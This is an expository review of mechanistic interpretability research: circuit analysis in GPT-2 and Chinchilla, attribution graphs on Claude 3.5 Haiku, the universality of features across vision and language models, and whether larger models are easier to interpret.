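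Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit is complete, both should deteriorate in the same way. This happened with randomly chosen sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for sets that would affect the two differently, they found some. The 87 per cent is therefore a fair measure of how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour, but too high as a measure of how much of the mechanism it contains.

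### The same tools on Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, the company's language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and focused on how the model produces the corresponding letter once it has determined the answer.

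The standard tools worked at this size. The researchers traced which components affect the output directly and swapped activations between prompts, and they found a small set of heads and MLP layers that mattered most for the final letter. Some of these heads, which they called correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer and copy it.

It was harder to say what these heads respond to. On ordinary questions, the researchers could compress what a head reads into very few dimensions with no loss of performance. Those dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option". But when they replaced the labels A to D with random letters, this account explained the heads' behaviour only in part, a limit that the ordinary questions had not revealed.

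Finding the important components scales well because an algorithm can do it, but interpreting them was no easier than before. A head in a model as large as Chinchilla may do many things besides the one under study. The analysis also started after the difficult step, so it left open how the model recognizes the correct answer.

### Tracing a single response

Heads and whole MLP layers are coarse units. To get finer ones, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used features that a second network extracts, much as a sparse autoencoder does. It combined these features into an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others while the model processed one prompt. The procedure has six steps.

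1. **Build a replacement.** Train a second network to imitate the MLP layers. An autoencoder copies activations at one point, whereas this network, a cross-layer transcoder, reproduces what the layers compute. Its features at layer k read the residual stream there and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

   a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k)x(k)), ŷ(m) = Σₖ≤ₘ D(k→m)a(k).

Here E(k) and D(k→m) are learned matrices, ŷ(m) is the imitation of layer m's output, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.
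2. **Fit it to one prompt.** Researchers run the original model on the prompt, freeze its attention patterns and normalization, and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original. The combination then reproduces the original output exactly.
3. **Calculate the connections.** The connection from feature s to feature t is aₛwₛₜ, the activation of s multiplied by the total weight of all direct paths from s to t, including those through frozen attention. A feature's incoming connections add up to its input before the threshold.
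4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps the features and connections that most influence the output. It typically removes nine in ten of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. **Label and group.** Researchers name the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. **Test.** Researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

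The last step is necessary because the replacement may produce the same output through a different mechanism. Step 2 guarantees that the outputs match, so matching outputs are not evidence that the mechanism is the same.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, with a transcoder of 30 million features. One case was a rhyming couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

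In the graph, features for the rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word and to the earlier word "like", which leads up to it. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one word at a time, to reach the end of the line before finding a word that rhymed and made sense.

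When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention at any other token did not change the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the corresponding point, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that features active at the line break influence the word that ends the next line, but not that the model always composes verse this way. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the other poems had none or the transcoder had missed them.

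### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The figure is rough, because they did not define that standard precisely and were judging their own method. They also say that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

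Many of the failures result from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out why the model attended there, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. The researchers called this "a kind of regression" because the 2021 method had explained that attention.

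The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of features active on the text after the label B. In a separate investigation, the team found features that seem to mark an answer as correct, and interventions confirmed that they matter. How attention uses them remained largely conjecture, which was much the same limit the Chinchilla study had reached two years earlier with a weaker tool.

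Other failures come from the replacement. When the team tried a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, which the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model made something up about a familiar name, a researcher has to know why the features for being unable to answer were inactive, but inactive features do not appear in the graph unless somebody thinks to add them.

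The tests in step 6 are less strict than they sound. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. Their way of intervening also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features within that range. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output, which the method does not guarantee.

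The team also tested more broadly how well a graph predicts one feature's influence on another. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing features. One layer after an intervention, the original model and the replacement model had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about near neighbours in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than predictions that depend on a long chain of steps.

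### Set beside the curve circuit

The Clarity team read the curve circuit from weights, so its account applies to every image. An attribution graph combines weights with the activations and attention patterns from one prompt, so researchers have to draw another graph to learn whether the same mechanism appears on a second prompt. If the two graphs are similar, that suggests the mechanism is general.

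Ameisen and colleagues also tried to analyse the model without relying on a particular prompt, using the virtual weights between features, which are the same for all inputs. Many of the strongest were interference weights and made no sense. Favouring pairs of features that are often active together produced more sensible lists of connections, but it let the statistics of the text influence the results more than the weights themselves did. It also missed cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

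Addition was the exception. When the team ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on these, most of the weights made sense. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the result is about 92, another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they yield 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed those for the 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

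The weights even explain why the model needs separate features for pairs such as "6 and 9". Before the threshold, a feature's input is a part u(a) from the first number plus a part v(b) from the second. Imagine a feature that detects sums of 5 in one step, and so is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)],

so if both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right does too, and the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An intermediate step has to come first. This is the sort of argument the circuits researchers had wanted, one that follows from the structure of the network and holds for all inputs. It was possible because the team could test every sum. Even so, the researchers had at first mislabelled several of these features when they saw only samples of text, and they expected to do worse on something like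 refusals.

Neither account is complete, but the Clarity team had at least built a working copy of the curve circuit by hand. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to run the replacement without the corrections of step 2. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer model and their largest transcoder for it, on prompts that the model completed correctly but without high confidence. The replacement produced the same next token as the model half the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement reproduced its activations considerably less accurately than the small model's replacement did.

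The newer method is quick, however, and works on behaviour far more complicated than detecting curves. Analysing the curve family took months. Lindsey and colleagues report that someone with practice usually gets the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, when the method works at all, though the tests take longer. Training the transcoder takes substantial resources, but a team does it only once per model.

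### Attention, neurons and curved representations

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme built the software with the group Decode Research, so that anyone could draw these graphs for popular models with public weights. Outsiders could then check the method on models that Anthropic had not chosen.

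Later that summer, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic addressed the most serious gap. An attention score is a product of the activations at two positions, so they broke it down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position, and added these to the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had considered this approach but worried about the number of pairs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active per token, which gives up to about 55,000 pairs for a single head and pair of tokens. The method can show why an induction head attends where it does, but it makes the graphs even larger.

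The choice of units is also an open question again. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found the features clearly better on every measure. Arora and colleagues' 2026 circuits, which consist of ordinary neurons, challenge that result.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, raises doubts about both kinds of unit. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives text as tokens rather than characters. The researchers found a family of features that each respond to a range of counts. Together, these features trace a single curve in the activations, with the count increasing along it.

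Certain attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the width of the line, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. The model then combines the space left with the length of the next word to determine whether the word fits. The team could explain this much more simply in terms of curves and rotations than as a graph of separate features. They also used this explanation to create a kind of optical illusion for the model by inserting certain characters into the text, which disrupted the heads and upset the count.

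## Whether different networks learn the same features and circuits

The Clarity team spent months on one family of neurons in one network. The value of that work depends partly on universality, the claim that other networks form analogous features and circuits. If another classifier contains the same curve circuit, people who study that classifier can use the team's findings instead of starting again.

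If the claim holds in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues suggested, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", and interpreting a new network would mostly mean recognizing known parts. If it holds only in part, some lessons would carry over, but researchers would have to learn others afresh for each model. If it is false, they wrote, the situation would be like a world in which every species had its own organelles and proteins, and it would make little sense to study cells in general.

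Two networks can resemble each other at three levels:

- **Whole representations.** A layer in each network carries much the same information, so that, for example, both treat the same pairs of images as similar.
- **Features.** Each network has a neuron or direction that responds to the same property.
- **Circuits.** Each network computes the feature from the same parts, with the same pattern of weights.

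Two networks can contain the same information but spread it over their neurons differently. Even if both have neurons that detect curves, the circuits that do this could differ.

### Curves in four classifiers

By 2020, researchers widely accepted that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters. Olah and colleagues argued that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising if those recurred across models too. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with quite different designs. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

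The circuits researchers called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet done enough work comparing networks. They suspected that universality was true but did not know whether the features they had found were typical. Both kinds of detector belong to early vision, where one would most expect different networks to learn the same features. The researchers offered no such comparison for detectors of dogs' heads or cars.

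Others had already compared networks more systematically. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent on ImageNet. For every pair of neurons in the same layer of two networks, the researchers calculated the correlation between their activations x and y,

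r = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓσᵧ),

where μ is a neuron's average activation and σ its standard deviation. They then paired each neuron in one network with its best match in the other. In the first layer, some neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, while the worst matches had correlations of only about 0.3. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

When Li and colleagues allowed each neuron only one partner, some of the pairs became much worse. They suggested that the networks might use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. For example, one might use six neurons for human faces and another five, leaving the sixth without a partner even though both networks represent faces equally well. Overall, they found that the networks shared small groups of dimensions, or subspaces, but not the directions of individual neurons within them.

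Two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur texture and one for dogs' bodies. If the fur detector fires on 100 of 1,000 image patches, and the dog detector fires on exactly the 90 of these that show dogs, the correlation between the two is 0.94. If the sample contained 90 patches of other furry animals instead of ten, the correlation would fall to 0.67, even though the neurons had not changed. Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which also picks up more complicated relationships, and got similar pairs. But any comparison of activations depends on the pictures used, so this does not remove the difficulty.

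Olah and colleagues therefore wanted a stricter test. Researchers would first characterize a feature thoroughly, then show that this feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many models. To show that the circuits are also analogous, they would have to find matching features over several layers and compare the weights connecting those features across models.

### High-low frequency detectors

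The project came closest to passing this test with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. Biologists had already found curve detectors in animals, but nobody had expected these neurons. InceptionV1 has fifteen of them in layer mixed3a. They often respond where a sharp object, such as the mesh of a microphone, stands in front of a blurred background. They also respond where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they detect more than the edges of objects.

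*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the Circuits thread, describes tests like those for the curve detectors. The researchers drew patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, rotated them, and varied the contrast between the two sides. Each of the fifteen neurons preferred a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

A network could build such a detector from oriented parts, or it could place unoriented parts side by side. InceptionV1 mostly does the second, using two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine detail and one for smoothness. The fine group excites a detector on one side of its receptive field and inhibits it on the other, and the smooth group does the reverse. To check the two groups, the researchers drew images with a single level of detail and rotated them. The groups' responses depended on the level of detail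 and changed little with rotation.

The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In each network, the neurons' orientations together covered the full circle, although the exact orientations differed slightly. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes also had a few possible examples.

They then analysed the input weights of these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. They set the number of input groups to two each time, so the number itself is not a finding. But in every network, one group responded to fine detail and the other to smoothness, with nearly mirror-image weights. In InceptionV1, a bottleneck just before mixed3a might have forced the weights into a few groups. That explanation is unlikely, because the other networks gave similar groups without such a bottleneck.

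This is evidence of a shared circuit as well as a shared feature, and it is better than any evidence available in March 2020. But it covers only one step between early layers, in convolutional networks trained mostly on the same photographs. The researchers also started from a feature they knew and looked for it elsewhere, so they could not measure what fraction of InceptionV1's features have no counterpart in other networks. That fraction is needed to choose between the strong and middle versions of the claim.

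### A comparison with mice

Olah and colleagues proposed a bolder test of universality, in which biologists would look in animals for a feature first discovered in an artificial network. Finding one would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, they wrote, and some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Researchers already used artificial vision models to predict the activity of biological neurons, and some features, such as curve detectors, seemed to exist in both artificial and biological networks.

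Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe neurons that come close. The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, then used it for something very like feature visualization. For each neuron they made 20 images that differed as much as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of that to the neuron's best image.

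The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight animals, the images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, which was somewhat below the prediction but well above the response to control images.

For many neurons, the 20 images revealed a receptive field with two parts, one that responded to a fixed pattern in a fixed place and one that responded to almost any piece of a particular texture, however it was shifted. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it, which produced 86 per cent of the response to the original 20. Images built as if the whole field responded to shiftable texture produced only 31 per cent. In about three quarters of neurons, the texture part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did, which makes these neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors.

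The researchers also used their model to study what such neurons might be for. They filled the bird and the background in photographs of birds with stripes of various widths and angles, then searched each picture for the piece that would excite a neuron most. For 99.1 per cent of the neurons, the best piece contained a boundary between bird and background. The stripes on the two sides differed only in width for 39.2 per cent of neurons, only in angle for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. Simulated simple cells, the textbook model of neurons that detect edges, mostly preferred a single set of stripes.

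Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that it "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision. They do not claim to have confirmed a prediction or shown that universality is true.

That caution seems right. The mouse neurons require a particular pattern on one side, whereas InceptionV1's detectors accept smoothness in general. The researchers ran the striped-bird tests on the predictive model, not on mice. That model is itself a convolutional network, although the 20-image results held up when they changed its architecture. Sophia Sanborn, one of the co-authors, had discussed links with neuroscience with the Clarity team, according to the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*, so she may have known of the suggestion. That could explain why the researchers noticed the parallel, but it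 would not have produced the two-part images, because the optimization did not reward differences in fineness.

The resemblance is also limited to features. Ding and colleagues studied wiring in a separate dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a map of its synapses, and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. They did not show that the two-part neurons receive input from one group of neurons for fine detail and another for smoothness, as they do in InceptionV1.

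### Several right answers to one problem

When networks trained on photographs learn the same features, it is hard to judge how remarkable this is, because nobody knows what other features they could have learned. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group composition, a task for which mathematicians have a complete list of the alternatives. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into a third. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, since one reordering followed by another is also a reordering. The network receives two members, a and b, and has to predict their combination, ab.

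Adding hours on a clock is a simpler case. A network can turn each hour into a rotation, add the angles, and compare the result with each possible answer c. If every hour stands for a rotation of k × 30 degrees, a suitable score is

cos(30° × k(a + b − c)),

which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct. Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, and the scores for three possible answers are as follows:

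| Rotation used | Score for 3 | Score for 4 | Score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | −1 |
| k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | −1 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| k = 1 and k = 5 added | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Either k = 1 or k = 5 alone is enough to find the answer, but k = 2 cannot distinguish three o'clock from nine. Using both k = 1 and k = 5 separates the right answer from four o'clock much more clearly. The task therefore has several good solutions of the same kind and does not determine which one to use.

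For other groups, matrices replace rotations. Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, the basic ways of writing its members as matrices ρ(a) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The score for an answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab because the product is then the identity matrix.

Chughtai and colleagues first reverse engineered one network trained on the 120 reorderings, and found that it used this algorithm with two of the representations. When they removed the neuron activity that carried ρ(ab) for the more important representation, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing activity they considered noise did not hurt performance and often improved it. They then trained two types of network on seven groups, with four random starts each, and all the networks used the same general algorithm.

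The networks learned different representations across 50 further runs on the 120 reorderings. The most common result was the same pair that the first network had learned, but some runs produced others, and the number of representations also varied. One of the available representations never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, but found only a weak tendency to do so. Of two representations with the same number of dimensions, the networks more often learned the one that performed worse for a given size of weights.

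Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality. The networks share a family of circuits, but which ones a given network contains partly depends on chance. A periodic table might still exist, with each network using some of the elements, but researchers would have to find out which ones. The high-low frequency detectors show a mild form of this, because each network's detectors cover the circle of orientations, but the exact set varies between networks.

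It is hard to judge how far this applies to ordinary models. Group composition has several exact solutions of similar quality, so chance plays a large part in which one a network learns. In networks that recognize photographs, features may vary less from one network to another in the early layers, where edges and curves are useful for almost everything, and more in the later layers.

### GPT-2 from five random starts

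Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seed. The shared architecture and training data favoured agreement. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will be fairly good by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer in the other copies with random weights, which approximately rotates the layer's axes. The rotated layer holds much the same information but no longer has its original neurons. A neuron i then gets the score

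ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a rotated one).

The score is high only if the match depends on individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5, though they acknowledged that they had no principled reason for choosing that threshold. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, a little over 1 per cent. The share was also a little over 1 per cent in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 4 per cent in GPT-2 small.

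The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter and to words that begin with it, and the researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to medical text, or when the previous token contains a comma. They are inactive most of the time but respond strongly when active, as expected of a neuron with one meaning. A neuron that had a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in all of them.

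*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also reports a pattern that recurs more reliably than the neurons themselves. From about halfway through the network, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set are more common. This pattern was nearly identical in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads also form in language models of many sizes.

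A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), examined when the shared neurons appear in five GPT-2 models. They formed early in training and their number grew, especially in deeper layers. Over 80 per cent of them were still universal at later stages. Although these neurons are few, disabling them raised the models' loss significantly.

On a strict reading, these results count against universality, since about 99 per cent of GPT-2 medium's neurons had no close counterpart in a model that differed only in its random seed. But superposition could also explain this, because if each feature is spread over many neurons, two models could have the same features and few matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. If so, counting matching neurons cannot show how many features the models share.

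### Two autoencoders for one model

Comparing the features that sparse autoencoders find in two models mixes differences between the models with differences between the autoencoders, because the autoencoders also start from random weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, to measure how much the learned features could differ. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Features also varied with the seed across three language models and several autoencoder designs. The older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on activity, was more consistent than TopK, a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

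If two different models shared 30 per cent of their features by this measure, the figure would be no lower than for one model compared with itself, so we could conclude almost nothing about universality from it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less discouraging account of the missing 70 per cent in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one would reappear in a new autoencoder. The stable features provided most of the information useful for reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

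They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. When a feature occupied several dimensions, the autoencoders found the right subspace every time but divided it into different directions on each run. Li and colleagues had reported a similar result for neurons in AlexNet eleven years earlier. The result also fits the later work on InceptionV1's curves, in which one block of directions covered every orientation. If many features are like this, counting matching directions will underestimate how much two models have in common, and comparing subspaces would make more sense.

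### Similar maps from different models

A further step is to compare whole representations and ignore individual units. Suppose one network has two independent neurons whose activations x and y have equal variance, and another has neurons with activations (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The distance between any two images' activations is the same in both networks, and a later layer can recover x and y from either. But no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

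Some studies test for this kind of similarity by joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a linear map. According to Gurnee and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the joined networks can perform almost as well as the originals. They also cite studies that found very little similarity between networks with different random starting weights, so the answer depends a good deal on how similarity is measured.

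In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT made a much broader claim, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become larger and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. Some of their evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. For a set of captioned pictures, they found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured the overlap. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models.

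The overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that pictures contain things no caption conveys, which limits how far image and text models can converge. Some of the agreement may also arise because researchers tend to build models in similar ways, rather than because of the structure of the world.

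Even a perfect score would leave much of the circuits researchers' question unanswered, because rotating a layer does not change which images are neighbours. Someone who knew the rotation between two networks could transfer the names of features from one to the other, but would still have to read each network's weights to learn how it computes those features.

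## Whether the method could reach much larger models

Even if every network contained the same parts, a language model would contain far more of them than InceptionV1. In the 80,000 Hours interview of 2021, Olah accepted that this was the main downside of circuits. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, the weights and constants that training adjusts. The largest language models had hundreds of billions. For GPT-3, with 175 billion, the ratio is

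175,000,000,000 / 50,000 = 3,500,000.

Suppose that one person could reverse engineer the circuit in a month, which is a low estimate, and that the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters. GPT-3 would then take one person 3.5 million months, or about 290,000 years.

Olah was still optimistic. He thought that larger models might be easier to read in some ways, and that recurring patterns would save a lot of work. Researchers could also study structures larger than circuits, or hire many more people. In his CVPR talk the year before, he had suggested comparing each new model with one that researchers already understood. He didn't think simply doing more of the same was the most promising approach, but he considered it more plausible than people might think.

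### From confused concepts to alien ones

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a graph Olah liked to use in 2019, which plots how readable models are against how powerful they are. Simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to read because anyone can interpret their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, so readability rises again until the model performs at about human level. Beyond that level, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

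If the theory is right, a larger model takes longer to read but is no harder to understand, which is why Olah could accept a translation as long as the Linux kernel. Nobody knows all of the kernel's tens of millions of lines, but programmers can maintain it because each of them understands some part. However, people divided the kernel into parts so that others could work on it, and networks are not trained with that aim.

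Olah's evidence in 2019 was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This was his own judgement about one pair of models, which also differ in design. Hubinger suspected that the fall in readability at the other end of the curve applied only to humans working unaided, and that a person with AI assistance might continue to understand the models.

Better evidence for the rising part came from CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) reported neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Gabriel Goh, who led the research, told Axios for *Seeing like an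 AI* (2021) that a majority of CLIP's neurons showed signs of this. Neuroscientists had found similar cells in people, including one that responds to the actress Halle Berry.

The early layers of CLIP looked much like those of other vision models. Towards the end, Olah said in the interview, the neurons represented the kinds of things found in a kindergarten class, including colours, shapes, seasons, weather and emotions. The finding also explained why CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a note with the word "iPod" on it. Olah didn't think this error was necessarily a serious safety problem, but he valued getting a concrete prediction from studying neurons.

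CLIP was a more capable model with more familiar concepts, as the theory requires, but it is hard to decide what counts as one concept. Its "morning" neuron responds to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes. Someone who didn't think of the word "morning" might reasonably have called it polysemantic. According to the article's credits, Cammarata also found neurons whose behaviour changes distinctly between medium and strong activations, so a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

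### Variety in the training data

A stronger model usually differs from a weaker one in size, design and training data all at once. Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, varied only the data. They trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different ones a network saw. Two of them then judged how many of the features they extracted from each network made sense. The table gives the averages over two networks and both judges:

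| Levels used in training | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on only 100 CoinRun levels could memorize them, and its features picked out irrelevant things in the background, whereas training on many levels forced a network to recognize the objects. Hilton and colleagues proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects but uses only a handful of visual patterns, and the researchers found readable features mainly in the layer that located objects. The hypothesis may explain why networks that learn Atari games had seemed to have so few readable features.

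The scores were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features readable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess which network they were looking at, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The researchers also tested the features by editing the network to make it blind to buzzsaws. It then lost to buzzsaws in 12.8 per cent of levels, up from 0.4 per cent. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it lost to buzzsaws in 32.2 per cent. The network therefore had ways of detecting buzzsaws that the readable feature did not include.

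Olah told 80,000 Hours that this was perhaps the most rigorous evidence that better models are more readable. It suggests that models are more readable when trained on varied data, as all large language models are, but the experiment did not compare networks of different sizes.

### Size, measured with people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the theory directly, reusing Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people choose which of two photographs excites a neuron. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet (the original name of InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model and collected more than 130,000 answers.

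None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine, and slightly less often for the newest designs than for the oldest. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate models were no easier to interpret.

Two models trained like CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures, differed from the others in that their later layers were more readable than their early ones. This agrees with Goh's discoveries, which were mostly in CLIP's late layers, but the early layers seem to have become less readable in exchange.

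Even 80 per cent overstates how interpretable the models are, because the test again used photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with slightly less extreme activations in two of the models, scores fell sharply, and people who had seen only feature visualizations did little better than chance. So people had learned to recognize what activates a unit most, but had learned much less about how it normally behaves.

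The study started with InceptionV1, so it doesn't contradict Olah's comparison with AlexNet. It also examined single units, which superposition can make hard to read even if the model's underlying concepts are crisp. To address that problem, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested directions from sparse autoencoders in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They also found that people could sometimes choose correctly in the earlier test without understanding the unit, by eliminating the wrong answer. When uninformative photographs replaced the helpful ones, people still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one model and 53.6 per cent for another. Correcting for this reversed the order of those two models.

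In the new test, people either clicked on the part of a picture where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86 |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and captions | 71.4 |
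| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 |

ViT-B is larger than ViT-S and scored higher, which slightly favours Olah's theory, although people described the two models' features about equally well. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use, and all scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features.

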